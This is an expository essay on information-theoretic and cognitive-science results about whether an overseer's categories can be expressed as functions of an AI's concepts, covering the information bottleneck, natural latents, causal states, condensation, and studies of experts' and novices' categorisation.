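Squared error treats every part of a situation as worth reconstructing. An agent usually cares about something more specific, such as whether a program is defective. The information bottleneck is a way of describing the best categories for such an agent. Let X be the situation, Y what the agent wants to know about it, and T the category it assigns. T may depend on Y only through X, because the agent sees only the situation. The agent chooses T to

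maximise I(Y;T) subject to I(X;T) ≤ λ.

I(Y;T) is the mutual information between the category and the target. I(X;T) measures how much the agent records about the situation, and λ is the agent's capacity. The assignment can be random, so a situation may belong to one category with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3. An overseer and an AI with the same purpose have the same Y but different values of λ.

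*Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck* (Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2023) extends successive refinement to this setting. Successive refinement holds when the coarse agent's category is a garbling of the fine agent's. By Blackwell's theorem, the finer categories are then at least as useful as the coarser ones for any decision that depends on X, even one unrelated to Y. The AI's categories would therefore be useful to the overseer even for questions that neither agent had in mind.

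Charvin and colleagues proved that refinement is always possible in three cases. In one, X and Y are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. In another, X and Y each have only two values, and the proof covers one coarse and one fine agent.

In the third case, the situation fully determines the target, as a program's code might determine whether the program is defective. Their proof uses a very simple solution in which the agent records the right answer with some probability and otherwise records a blank. An agent with more capacity leaves fewer blanks. They call this solution "not very interesting", and it is unclear whether other optimal solutions also nest.

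For other cases, Charvin and colleagues found a geometric test. Learning that a situation is in some category changes the probabilities of the possible situations. With three possible situations, we can draw each category's probabilities as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. If a category mixes several finer ones, its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. So if refinement holds, every point for the coarse agent lies inside the shape spanned by the fine agent's points. The converse also holds if different mixtures of the fine agent's categories always give different probabilities.

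The test fails in the six-state example with cells {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Any mixture of these cells gives states 3 and 4 the same probability, but the overseer's category {1,2,3} includes state 3 and excludes state 4.

Charvin and colleagues applied the test to small problems with randomly chosen probabilities. Exact refinement often failed, especially when the finer agent had only enough capacity to use two categories. Two points span only a line segment, and the best pair of points usually moved along a curve as capacity grew, so the coarse agent's points fell slightly off the finer agent's segment. Once the finer agent had enough capacity for a third category, its points spanned a triangle, which was more likely to contain the coarse agent's points.

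Charvin and colleagues used unique information to measure how badly refinement fails. Let T₁ be the coarse agent's category and T₂ the fine agent's. Unique information is the smallest value of I(X; T₁ | T₂), the information T₁ provides about the situation X beyond what T₂ provides, over all the ways the two categories could be related. It is zero exactly when refinement holds. They took the minimum because the bottleneck specifies how each agent's category depends on the situation, but not how the randomness in the two agents' choices is related. The minimum can therefore understate how badly refinement fails for two real agents, whose random errors may be independent.

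The losses were small, typically one or two orders of magnitude below the total information that the two agents' categories carry about the situation. In the six problems that Charvin and colleagues show in detail, the largest loss for any pair of capacities was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of this total, and it never exceeded 5.4 per cent in any problem they studied. *Successive Refinement and Coarsening of the Information Bottleneck*, an earlier workshop paper by Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, tests the opposite direction, with a long series of sets of categories in which each set slightly compresses the one before it. These categories nest by construction, and they stayed close to the best possible trade-off, with the clearest shortfalls near the points where two categories merged.

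These problems are tiny. The six examples have between three and seven possible situations, and the largest problem the researchers tried had twenty situations and ten values of the target. The losses did not grow with size within that range, but a program or a medical record has far more possible values. The researchers also drew the probabilities at random, whereas real situations are highly structured, and their algorithm can settle on categories that are not quite the best. A loss that is a small share of the total can still be large for the overseer. If the two agents' categories contained 20 bits about a situation and the overseer's contributed 1 bit of that, a loss of 5 per cent of the total would equal her entire contribution.

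### Different purposes

An overseer and an AI may also want to know different things. Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz (2017), in *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem*, studied a chain of agents in which each sees only what the previous one recorded and each has its own target. In their counterexample, the situation has two independent parts, X₁ and X₂, and the first agent needs to know only X₁ while the second needs to know only X₂.

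The first agent's record U contains I(X;U) = I(X₁;U) + I(X₂;U | X₁) bits about the situation. Only the first term is useful to that agent, so if it reaches a given level of usefulness with as few bits as possible, the second term is zero. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent, the record then contains no information about X₂ and is useless to the second agent.

If the AI is the first agent and the overseer's concept is X₂, then H(overseer | AI) equals the full entropy of her concept, as with the parcel depot and fragility. A larger capacity doesn't help, because the AI uses it to record X₁ more accurately. Once it knows X₁ perfectly, its most compact record stops growing.

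The argument depends on capacity being scarce. An AI that has recorded all of X₁ and has spare capacity could also record X₂ without doing any worse at its own task. The theorem doesn't determine whether it would. The argument also depends on X₁ and X₂ being independent. If fragile parcels tend to be light, a depot that records weight has some information about fragility, but only what can be inferred from weight.

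Categories can also nest when agents have different targets. Yang and colleagues proved that refinement holds when the situation is a fair coin toss and each agent wants to predict a different noisy copy of the result. Each agent's best record is then a noisy copy of the toss, with less noise for the more capable agent. They found the same for normal variables when each target is the same quantity plus independent noise. In these examples, the agents need the same information to predict their different targets. A safety reviewer and an AI that repairs programs might be in this position if both need to know whether a program writes to memory it shouldn't.

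Real agents' purposes often overlap to some degree. Information-theoretic bounded rationality is a framework for agents that must balance the usefulness of information against the resources needed to process it. Charvin and colleagues describe it as maximising an agent's utility, its measure of how good an outcome is, while limiting the mutual information between the situation and the agent's representation of it. They cite, among other work, *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (2015) by Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues. The information bottleneck is the case in which information about a target replaces utility.

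The distinctions an AI makes depend on both how useful they are and how much it loses by processing information. Suppose half of all programs crash and, independently, half leak data. The AI earns 10 points for correctly saying whether a program crashes and 1 point for correctly saying whether it leaks, and it loses c points for each bit it processes. If a yes-or-no question has equally likely answers and a right answer earns u points, the error rate that maximizes the AI's expected net score is 1/(1 + 2^(u/c)). A stronger AI has a smaller c.

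| Price per bit | Error on crashes (worth 10 points) | Error on leaks (worth 1 point) | Error on leaks if they are worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| 1 point | 0.1% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.2 points | almost 0 | 3% | 50% |

If each bit the AI processes deducts 2 points from its score, it processes about 0.8 bit about crashes and only 0.02 bit about leaks, so its categories are almost entirely about crashes. A reviewer who faces the same deduction but cares ten times as much about leaks would have categories almost entirely about leaks, and the two sets would crosscut severely. If the deduction for the AI falls to 0.2 points per bit, it detects leaks as reliably as it used to detect crashes, and as reliably as the reviewer does. But if leaks are worth nothing to the AI, its error on them stays at 50 per cent for any deduction above zero. The mismatch is therefore permanent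 only when a distinction makes no difference to any of the AI's goals, because greater capacity can remove it when the AI values the distinction even a little.

A difference in capacity alone thus tends to produce boundary mismatch, which shrinks as the AI improves, while a difference in purpose can produce missing distinctions, which may not shrink. The theorems support this only as a tendency. In Equitz and Cover's three-value example, an agent with more capacity and the same purpose loses a distinction for a while, and in Yang and colleagues' examples with coins and normal variables, agents with different purposes have categories that nest. The result that boundary mismatch shrinks holds exactly only in simple cases such as the interval, and it depends on the AI dividing the quantity the overseer cares about more and more finely. The near-refinability bounds are much more general, but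 they limit only how inefficient a description designed to nest can be, not how far two separately chosen sets of categories cut across each other.

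## When is an overseer's concept guaranteed to be a function of the AI's?

If nobody designs an AI's categories around the overseer's, she needs another reason to expect hers to be functions of the AI's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives one for concepts that can be inferred from any one of several separate parts of a situation. Its theorems are about latent variables, or latents, which are quantities, such as the bias of a coin, that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses in its model to explain its observations. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures, so matching predictions don't show that two agents share any concepts.

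### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose an agent divides what it observes into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements at two places or times. A latent mediates between the parts if they are independent given the latent. For example, the bias of a die mediates between the first 500 rolls and the next 500, because once an agent knows the bias, the first 500 rolls don't help it predict the next 500.

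A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it. If the parts are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because any one patch shows it.

A latent can meet either condition without the other. X₁ itself always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. But X₁ is redundant only if X₂ also determines it, which is unusual. A constant is always redundant, but it mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are independent.

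Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it is both a mediator and redundant. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. It is also approximately a mediator, because molecular motion is chaotic enough that the detailed states of two chunks some distance apart are almost independent given the temperature.

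Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂ and the two parts have nothing else in common. The interesting cases are usually approximate, like the gas example.

### The translatability theorem

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent. R can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so for any fixed value of M the two results are also independent. If R could be either "red" or "blue" for that value of M, the two results would sometimes differ. They never do, so R has only one possible value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

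Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice (here, the overseer) and Bob (the AI). Both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations and divide them into the same two parts, and each uses a mediator to explain the connection between the parts. By the translatability theorem, Alice's mediator is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

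The "if" half follows directly, since a natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each is a mediator. A guarantee that covers every mediator Bob could choose must cover these two, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the definition of redundancy. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they differ only in how the agents label the values.

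The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function can be. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁, which mediates just as well as X₁ itself. So the theorem by itself supports only the weakest of the three claims about coarsening, that some function exists.

The guarantee is more informative when the mediator is small. Suppose an AI reads X₁, keeps a short summary, and predicts X₂ from the summary as well as anyone could from all of X₁. The summary is then a mediator, so Alice's concept must be a function of it, even if the AI had to discard almost everything else about X₁.

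### The approximate version

When the conditions hold only roughly, the loss is limited:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The first term on the right is the information that the two parts still share once M is known, which is zero if M is an exact mediator. Each of the other two terms is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one of the parts, which is zero if R is an exactly redundant latent.

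Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator. Her first record is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually give the same answer unless the bias is close to 1/2. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bit of uncertainty about the first record. The simplest form of the theorem includes this error once for each batch, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bit on H(record | bias). But the first batch determines its own record exactly, so its error is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bit. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bit, or 4 per cent of the record's 1 bit of entropy.

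Carol's record has two values, while an AI that tracks the exact bias distinguishes far more, so this is an example of a capacity gap. Her record isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If she knows only that heads was more common in the first batch, the share of heads could be 55 or 95 per cent, so the exact count would still help her predict the second batch. Her record is still almost a function of the AI's latent, because the proof requires only redundancy of her concept.

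### If the overseer predicts badly

The translatability theorem assumes that Alice predicts the observations as well as Bob and that her latent explains everything the parts have in common. A weaker overseer will often meet neither condition. But the proof that a mediator determines a redundant latent uses only one probability distribution, which can be the AI's. The overseer only has to supply a rule for classifying X₁ and a rule for classifying X₂. If the AI's latent mediates between the parts, and the overseer's two verdicts always agree under the AI's distribution, then the AI's latent determines the overseer's verdict, regardless of how well she predicts. This extension follows from Wentworth and Lorell's proof, though it goes beyond the theorem they state for two agents.

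For example, someone who reads neither Czech nor Polish can learn to tell them apart on almost any page, because only Czech uses the letter ř and only Polish uses ł. She couldn't predict a sentence in either language, but any AI latent that explains everything two pages of a book have in common must determine the book's language.

If the AI's latent is an exact mediator but her verdicts on X₁ and X₂ sometimes disagree, the best-union error for her verdict on X₁ is at most the rate at which they disagree. Suppose she calls X₁ "Czech" in 90 per cent of the cases in one of the AI's cells. Her two verdicts are independent within the cell, so they disagree at least 10 per cent of the time, whatever she tends to say about X₂. Labelling the whole cell "Czech" gets her verdict on X₁ wrong 10 per cent of the time. The error is likewise no greater than the disagreement rate in every other cell, so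 the bound holds on average. In the coin example, Carol's two records disagree in about 1.8 per cent of cases, and the best guess from the bias is wrong in about 1.3 per cent.

Developers could therefore check part of the guarantee without examining the AI's internals, by showing the overseer separate parts of the same situations and counting how often she contradicts herself. They would still have to divide the situations into parts that the AI's latent mediates between.

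Exact mediation is a strong requirement. Suppose two gauges both show which of six equally likely states has occurred. An AI with the cells {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} doesn't have a mediator, because the gauges still share 1 bit of information within each cell. A mediator between these gauges must separate all six states. The theorem avoids the crosscutting in this example by assuming that the AI has enough capacity to record everything the parts share.

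If the AI falls short, the shortfall is added to the bound. With the three cells above, the shortfall is 1 bit. This equals the entire entropy of the overseer's category {1,2,3}, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the actual loss is 1/3 bit. An AI with the cells {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6} has the same 1-bit shortfall but retains no information about her category.

The bound is weakest for rare categories. At the parcel depot, "fragile or not" had an entropy of only 0.08 bit, so an AI whose latent misses 0.1 bit of what two descriptions of a parcel share could lack the concept. Two chapters of a novel may share hundreds of bits, so an AI could predict one from the other very well and still miss far more than 0.1 bit.

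Many of the things overseers look for are also not redundant. A security flaw may be in one line of one file, with no sign of it elsewhere in the program. A latent that explains what the files have in common needn't include the flaw, though the AI may record it separately as a detail of that file. Choosing different parts can help. If the parts are the program's code and a log of what it did when it ran, a flaw that shows in both is redundant across them, but a back door that nobody has triggered yet won't show in the log.

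### Causal states

Another result covers categories that make a difference to what happens later. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) consider an observer who watches a sequence of events and sorts the possible histories into categories. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that any partition of histories that predicts as well as the causal states is a refinement of them, except on a set of histories with probability zero. If it weren't, at least one of its cells would mix histories that imply different probabilities for the future. Knowing only that the history is in that cell leaves more uncertainty about the future, on average, than knowing the history itself, so the partition would predict worse than the causal states.

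If the overseer's category depends only on the probabilities of future events, as "more likely than not to leak data within a month" does, then it is a union of causal states. It is therefore also a union of the categories of any AI that predicts perfectly from the same history. Her category doesn't have to be redundant, because this guarantee covers only AIs whose categories are groups of histories, while Bob can use any mediator. The guarantee does require perfect prediction, because an AI with limited capacity may merge histories whose futures differ only slightly or only in rare cases.

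Causal states also give an example of a weaker agent with coarser concepts. Suppose an alarm will ring at a time that depends on when somebody set it. An overseer who predicts one minute ahead needs only the categories "about to ring" and "not yet". Someone who predicts two minutes ahead has to divide "not yet" into "two minutes left" and "longer", and someone who predicts three minutes ahead has to divide "longer" again. As Shalizi and Crutchfield explain, the partition for predicting one more step always refines the previous one. So if the overseer and the AI each use the coarsest categories that predict perfectly over their own horizon, and the overseer's horizon is shorter, the overseer's categories are coarsenings of the AI's. Having fewer categories does not guarantee this, as the interval example shows.

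By the same theorem, the AI's concepts can be coarser than the overseer's. Suppose tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, so the causal states are "wet today" and "dry today". An overseer who also keeps track of yesterday's weather has four categories and predicts no better. If the AI has found the two causal states, the overseer's categories refine the AI's. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the causal states as the coarsest partition that predicts this well, so an agent that organises its knowledge better may have fewer categories. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next 80 per cent of the time, H(overseer | AI) is about 0.72 bit. This missing information about yesterday's weather doesn't improve the forecast, but the overseer may want it for some other reason.

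### Condensation

An ontology contains many concepts, some broader than others, and agents can divide the same knowledge among those concepts in different ways. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives conditions under which two agents will divide it similarly. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

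Putting everything in one compressed notebook saves space, but the clerk must fetch all of it to answer even the simplest question. A separate notebook for each question repeats material that several answers need. Shared material, such as differential equations, is better kept in its own notebook and tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics.

In the mathematical version, the answers are the variables an agent wants to describe and the notebooks are latents. For any set of questions, the average amount of text the clerk fetches can't be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) reports that Eisenstat proved a perfect condensation requires redundancy, meaning that each variable a latent helps to explain must be enough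 on its own to determine the latent. The broader latents must also account for the dependence among narrower ones.

If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same variables, they agree concept by concept. Each latent in either agent's description, together with all the broader latents above it, is a function of the corresponding group of latents in the other's. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which a single latent explains everything the variables share.

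One illustration of the theory uses 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, arranged in two groups. An efficient description has latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the full set just as compactly, but to reconstruct only the last few points, it would need all the earlier ones. Two agents that predict equally well can therefore fail to share concepts, unless both organise what they know so that they can answer narrow questions using little of it.

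The theory may also narrow the search for the concept of an overseer who sees only some of the variables. Gillen and Chiang prove that all the latents that help explain more than one of these variables together form a mediator between them, or nearly so if the condensation is nearly perfect. If the overseer can determine her concept from any one of the variables she sees, it must be a function of those latents, and developers could ignore the AI's other latents.

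Perfect condensations are rare, so the approximate case matters more. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes what its author expects, but has not proved, for nearly perfect condensations. It calls latents well separated if no two broad ones help to explain almost the same set of variables. If both agents' latents are well separated, they should match one to one. If only the overseer's are, the AI's latents should form groups, each matching one of the overseer's latents. Without any separation, each latent of one agent should still be a function of a small set of the other's.

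The overseer's latent and the AI's group determine each other, so they contain about the same information. The grouping resembles a coarsening only because the AI divides that information into more variables.

Eisenstat's example of agreement without separation is a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at each moment. One agent might record the point's position halfway through, then at the quarters, and so on. Another might start with the position a third of the way through. The agents record different positions first, and their two sets of variables crosscut much as the railway's and the museum's age bands do. But each agent can closely estimate a position that the other records early from a few of its own recorded at about the same stage.

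Demski points out that some data has no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The theory also doesn't count the computation the clerks use to follow the instructions in the notebooks. The theorems are hard to apply to oversight because they compare two agents who both describe the same variables efficiently and in full. An overseer who has room for only a few of the notebooks can't describe the variables in full, so the theorems don't determine which few she will keep.

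### Will an AI's concepts be alien?

How much these theorems help an overseer depends on how many of her concepts meet their conditions. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think this already happens to a large extent. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before they hear it. Neural networks also appear to represent many concepts that people recognise, and different networks seem to converge on similar ones.

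Wentworth and Lorell also offer an informal explanation. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel will tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it.

This evidence varies in how well it supports convergence. Human babies share a type of brain with the adults who coined the words, so their success is only weak evidence that a differently built mind would form the same concepts. Language models learn from human writing, and may share human concepts for that reason rather than because the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts.

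Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, compares his expectations with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky mostly expects AIs to have ontologies fundamentally unlike ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", from an earlier list of reasons to expect disaster. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky's view of AI ontologies has about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right, and that if it is, a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate.

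In the most extreme version of the view, which Wentworth presents as a simplification, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the AI. In the more realistic version, the translation exists but is long, so building it into the AI would require specifying it very precisely. The translatability theorem can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't limit the length of the function.

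In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky qualified the position he took in the list. He expected some overlap in concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about what an agent can do with things, and the least in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because nothing in it corresponds to effort, though he thought this concept might be general enough to have a counterpart. He thought human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) depend heavily on the thinker's internals.

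Yudkowsky also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning could point an AI at a chosen goal, even if a reasonably short translation were available. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he didn't expect machine learning to do this reliably either.

Yudkowsky's ordering fits the theorems fairly well. Electrons affect many kinds of measurements, so evidence about them is highly redundant. What a person finds easy to understand depends on her as well as on the explanation, so an AI can't determine it from the explanation alone. But another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that anything that predicts people well has to model their internals, including their values. Wentworth and Lorell's result makes this argument more precise. If a student's mistakes on Monday and her mistakes on Friday each reveal what she finds difficult, then an AI whose latent explains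 everything the two sets of mistakes have in common must represent what she finds difficult in some form.

The argument is weaker for values than for difficulty. An overseer may use "good" to mean what she would endorse after careful thought, which people's behaviour reveals less reliably than what they choose. If two samples of her behaviour don't each determine what she would endorse, her concept isn't redundant across them, and an AI could predict both samples perfectly without representing it. Even if the AI does represent the concept, it may use it only to model her and not to choose its own actions.

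## Do human experts' categories subdivide those of novices?

Experts classify things in their field more competently than novices do, and today's scientists more competently than their predecessors did. Sometimes the more competent group's categories subdivide the other group's. But in the best-known experiment, the experts' categories cut across the novices', and in the history of science, some distinctions disappeared as theories improved.

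### Sorting physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems. They sorted the problems by how similar the solutions would be, without pencil and paper. The experts made about as many groups as the novices (8.4 and 8.6 on average), but they used different categories. Experts and novices shared only five of the 20 labels that at least two experts or at least two novices gave.

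The novices mostly sorted the problems by the objects and terms in them, such as springs, pulleys and friction, while the experts sorted them by the law of physics that solves them. For example, seven of the eight novices grouped together two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts grouped one of those two with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. Each group joined a pair of problems that the other tended to separate, so neither group's categories subdivide the other's.

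In textbook problems, certain objects tend to appear with certain laws. To separate the two, Chi and colleagues assembled 20 more problems in which the objects and the laws varied roughly independently. Two of these describe the same man lowering himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a block. In one, the solver must find the tension in the rope, which requires an analysis of forces. In the other, the solver must find the man's speed when he lands, which requires conservation of energy. The table shows two of the groups that one novice made, with each problem's number placed under the law used to solve it.

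| Novice's group | Forces | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| "Always a block of some mass hanging down" | 11, 12 | 16, 19 |
| "Inclined plane" | 3, 14 | 5 |

If these seven problems are equally likely, knowing which law applies removes only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about the novice's group, and the best-union error is 3/7. This is a missing distinction, but the researchers chose the problems to produce it. With ordinary textbook problems, an expert's category would give some information about the novice's.

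A fourth-year undergraduate's sorting of the same 20 problems came close to the common refinement of the two sortings. He had separate groups for force problems with pulleys, springs and inclined planes, and he separated the spring problems that needed energy from those that needed forces. A professor put most of the force problems in a single group. If the undergraduate is typical, students on the way to expertise first divide the novice's categories by law and later stop dividing the laws by object. But he is only one student, and he often chose a different law from the professor's.

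The novices and the experts had the same instructions, so a difference in purpose does not explain the mismatch. The novices were trying to group problems with similar solutions, but they used the objects as a clue because they could not yet see which law applied. The experts' categories crosscut the novices' groups, but fit the concept the novices were trying to apply better than those groups did. The experts' categories would help an overseer in the novices' position work out how to solve a problem, but would be a poor guide if she wanted to find every problem with an inclined plane.

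Chi and colleagues tested very few people, and their two groups were far apart in training. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, describes many follow-up studies, inside and outside physics, which often use the same kind of card sorting. The results do not always match those of Chi and colleagues. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave three introductory classes a similar task that included some of the original problems, and reported contrasting findings. "Novice" covers people with a wide range of skill, so the sharp contrast between novices who sort by objects and experts who sort by laws may hold only at the extremes.

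### Trees and diseases

Categories of plants and animals come closer to refinement. People arrange living things in ranks, so that "tree" includes "oak" and "oak" includes "white oak". Atran, Estin and colleagues compared Americans with Maya who manage forests, and found that the Americans' knowledge was concentrated at a somewhat higher rank than the Maya's. To the extent that the two groups differ only in rank, the less knowledgeable Americans' categories are unions of the Maya's. The researchers considered this difference secondary, because both groups gave a special place to the same middle rank, that of "oak".

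Experts on the same trees can also categorize them differently, depending on what they need their knowledge for. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance staff to sort tree species. The taxonomists and maintenance staff both sorted largely by physical form, though they weighted features differently. The landscape workers sorted by use, such as whether a tree is suitable for planting along a street. Trees from one botanical family can have different uses, and trees from different families can have the same use, so the landscapers' categories crosscut the taxonomists'.

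When the researchers asked which trees would share some property, the taxonomists and maintenance staff gave answers that matched how they had sorted the trees, but the landscape workers did not. Landscape workers evidently have more than one way of grouping trees and choose among them according to the task, so a single sorting shows only some of the distinctions a person can make. *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* (Solomon, Medin and Lynch, 1999) makes the related point that categorization is only one of several functions of concepts.

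Even when people agree on what belongs in a category, they may disagree about its best examples. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how well each of 48 trees exemplified the category "tree", and the two groups' ratings followed different patterns. An overseer who explained a word with typical examples could mislead an expert, even if both applied the word to the same things.

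In medicine, experts and lay people share much the same goal of treating disease. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, suggests that this is why medical categories so often replace popular ones, while popular names for plants and animals survive beside the scientific ones. Sometimes doctors keep the popular category and subdivide it, as with type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Sometimes they abandon it, as with "dropsy", an old name for swelling caused by excess fluid. Heart, kidney or liver failure can cause dropsy, but many patients with these conditions have no swelling, so dropsy is not a union of the modern diagnoses. A patient who wants to be cured loses nothing when her doctor stops using the word, unless she has a separate reason to care about the swelling.

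### Concepts that split and concepts that merge

The psychologist Susan Carey, who studies how children and scientists acquire new concepts, distinguishes differentiation, in which one concept becomes two, from coalescence, in which two become one. *What changes in conceptual change* (diSessa and Sherin, 1998) explains that if a concept is simply a set of things, differentiation splits a set into parts and coalescence forms the union of two sets. On that view, differentiation refines the original concepts and coalescence coarsens them.

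One split and one merger are enough to make two partitions crosscut. Suppose the less capable agent sorts the six states from earlier into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. The more capable agent splits the first category and merges the other two, so it also has three categories: {1}, {2} and {3,4,5,6}. It can tell state 1 from state 2, but can no longer tell states in {3,4} from states in {5,6}. H(overseer | AI) is 2/3 bit, and the best-union error for {3,4} is 1/3.

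The standard example of differentiation is heat and temperature. In *When Heat and Temperature Were One*, Marianne Wiser and Carey (1983) studied the writings of a group of experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence and argued that they had a single concept where physicists now have two. A cup of boiling water is at a higher temperature than a bath of warm water, but the bath can melt more ice. A person with the single concept, asked which has more heat, may therefore sometimes say the cup and sometimes the bath.

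This differentiation is more complicated than splitting a set into subsets. If a person's verdicts sometimes follow temperature and sometimes follow the quantity of heat, even both quantities together don't determine her verdicts, because they also depend on which of the two she had in mind. A physicist would need to model her attention as well as the water to reproduce her verdicts.

Carey's examples of coalescence, the merging of concepts that an earlier theory kept separate, include a change Galileo made to Aristotle's physics. Aristotle distinguished natural motion, such as a stone falling, from violent motion, such as a thrown stone rising. Galileo gave up the distinction. Someone who still sorted motions this way would find the distinction missing from Galileo's physics, even though dropping it made the physics better. Greater competence can therefore remove distinctions as well as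 add them.

Physicists also stopped treating cold as a thing in its own right. The Florentine experimenters thought that ice gives off cold in the way that fire gives off heat. In modern physics, heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones and nothing flows the other way. Ezquerra and Ezquerra-Romano (2021), in *From Thermosensation to the Concept of Temperature*, write that cold "does not represent any physical magnitude". But the everyday category can still be defined in terms of other quantities. "Cold weather" is roughly a range of temperatures. "Cold to the touch" depends largely on temperature and how fast the material conducts heat, which is why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same drawer. Physicists can therefore still predict what people will call cold.

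Philosophers disagree about how deep these changes go. Norsen (2010) argues in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that "temperature" kept its identity and meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding theory, even though physicists redefined it and learned fundamental new facts about it. If Norsen is right, a new definition alone is no evidence that the old and new categories crosscut. To find out whether they do, one has to check whether they sort particular cases differently.

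### Planets and the no-overlap principle

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that some scientific changes alter which things belong together, and that this limits translation. Under his no-overlap principle, two kind terms, such as "dog", "gold" or "planet", may apply to the same thing only if one kind contains the other. A dog can be an animal, because the kind "animal" contains the kind "dog", but no dog is a cat. If people discovered a creature that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redesign part of their classification, not just add a word for it.

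Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, applies the no-overlap principle to "planet". Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy had seven planets: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. After Copernicus, the Sun and Moon left the list and the Earth joined it. The old and new kinds share five members, but neither contains the other. Kuhn concludes that Ptolemy's classification cannot express the Copernican claim "planets travel around the sun", because adding the new kind to the old scheme would break the principle.

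Suppose a Copernican sorts the eight bodies into planets, the Sun and the Moon. No union of these categories exactly matches Ptolemy's "planet". The closest one combines all three and is wrong only about the Earth. To get the old category exactly, the Copernican has to split her "planet" category and remove the Earth. She can easily do this, because she can tell the Earth from Mars, but the result is a list of bodies and not a kind in her astronomy.

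A list is also a poor guide to new cases. In 1610 Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter and called them planets. A list of Ptolemy's seven planets excludes these moons, while a rule such as "whatever moves against the background of the fixed stars" includes them. Both the list and the rule fit the original seven, and Ptolemy's own use of the word did not require a choice between them. A translator who wants to apply an old category to a new object therefore needs to know what the category was for. McDowell (2025) reads Kuhn in this way, and argues that understanding an old scientific vocabulary means recognising the problems that its classification was meant to solve.

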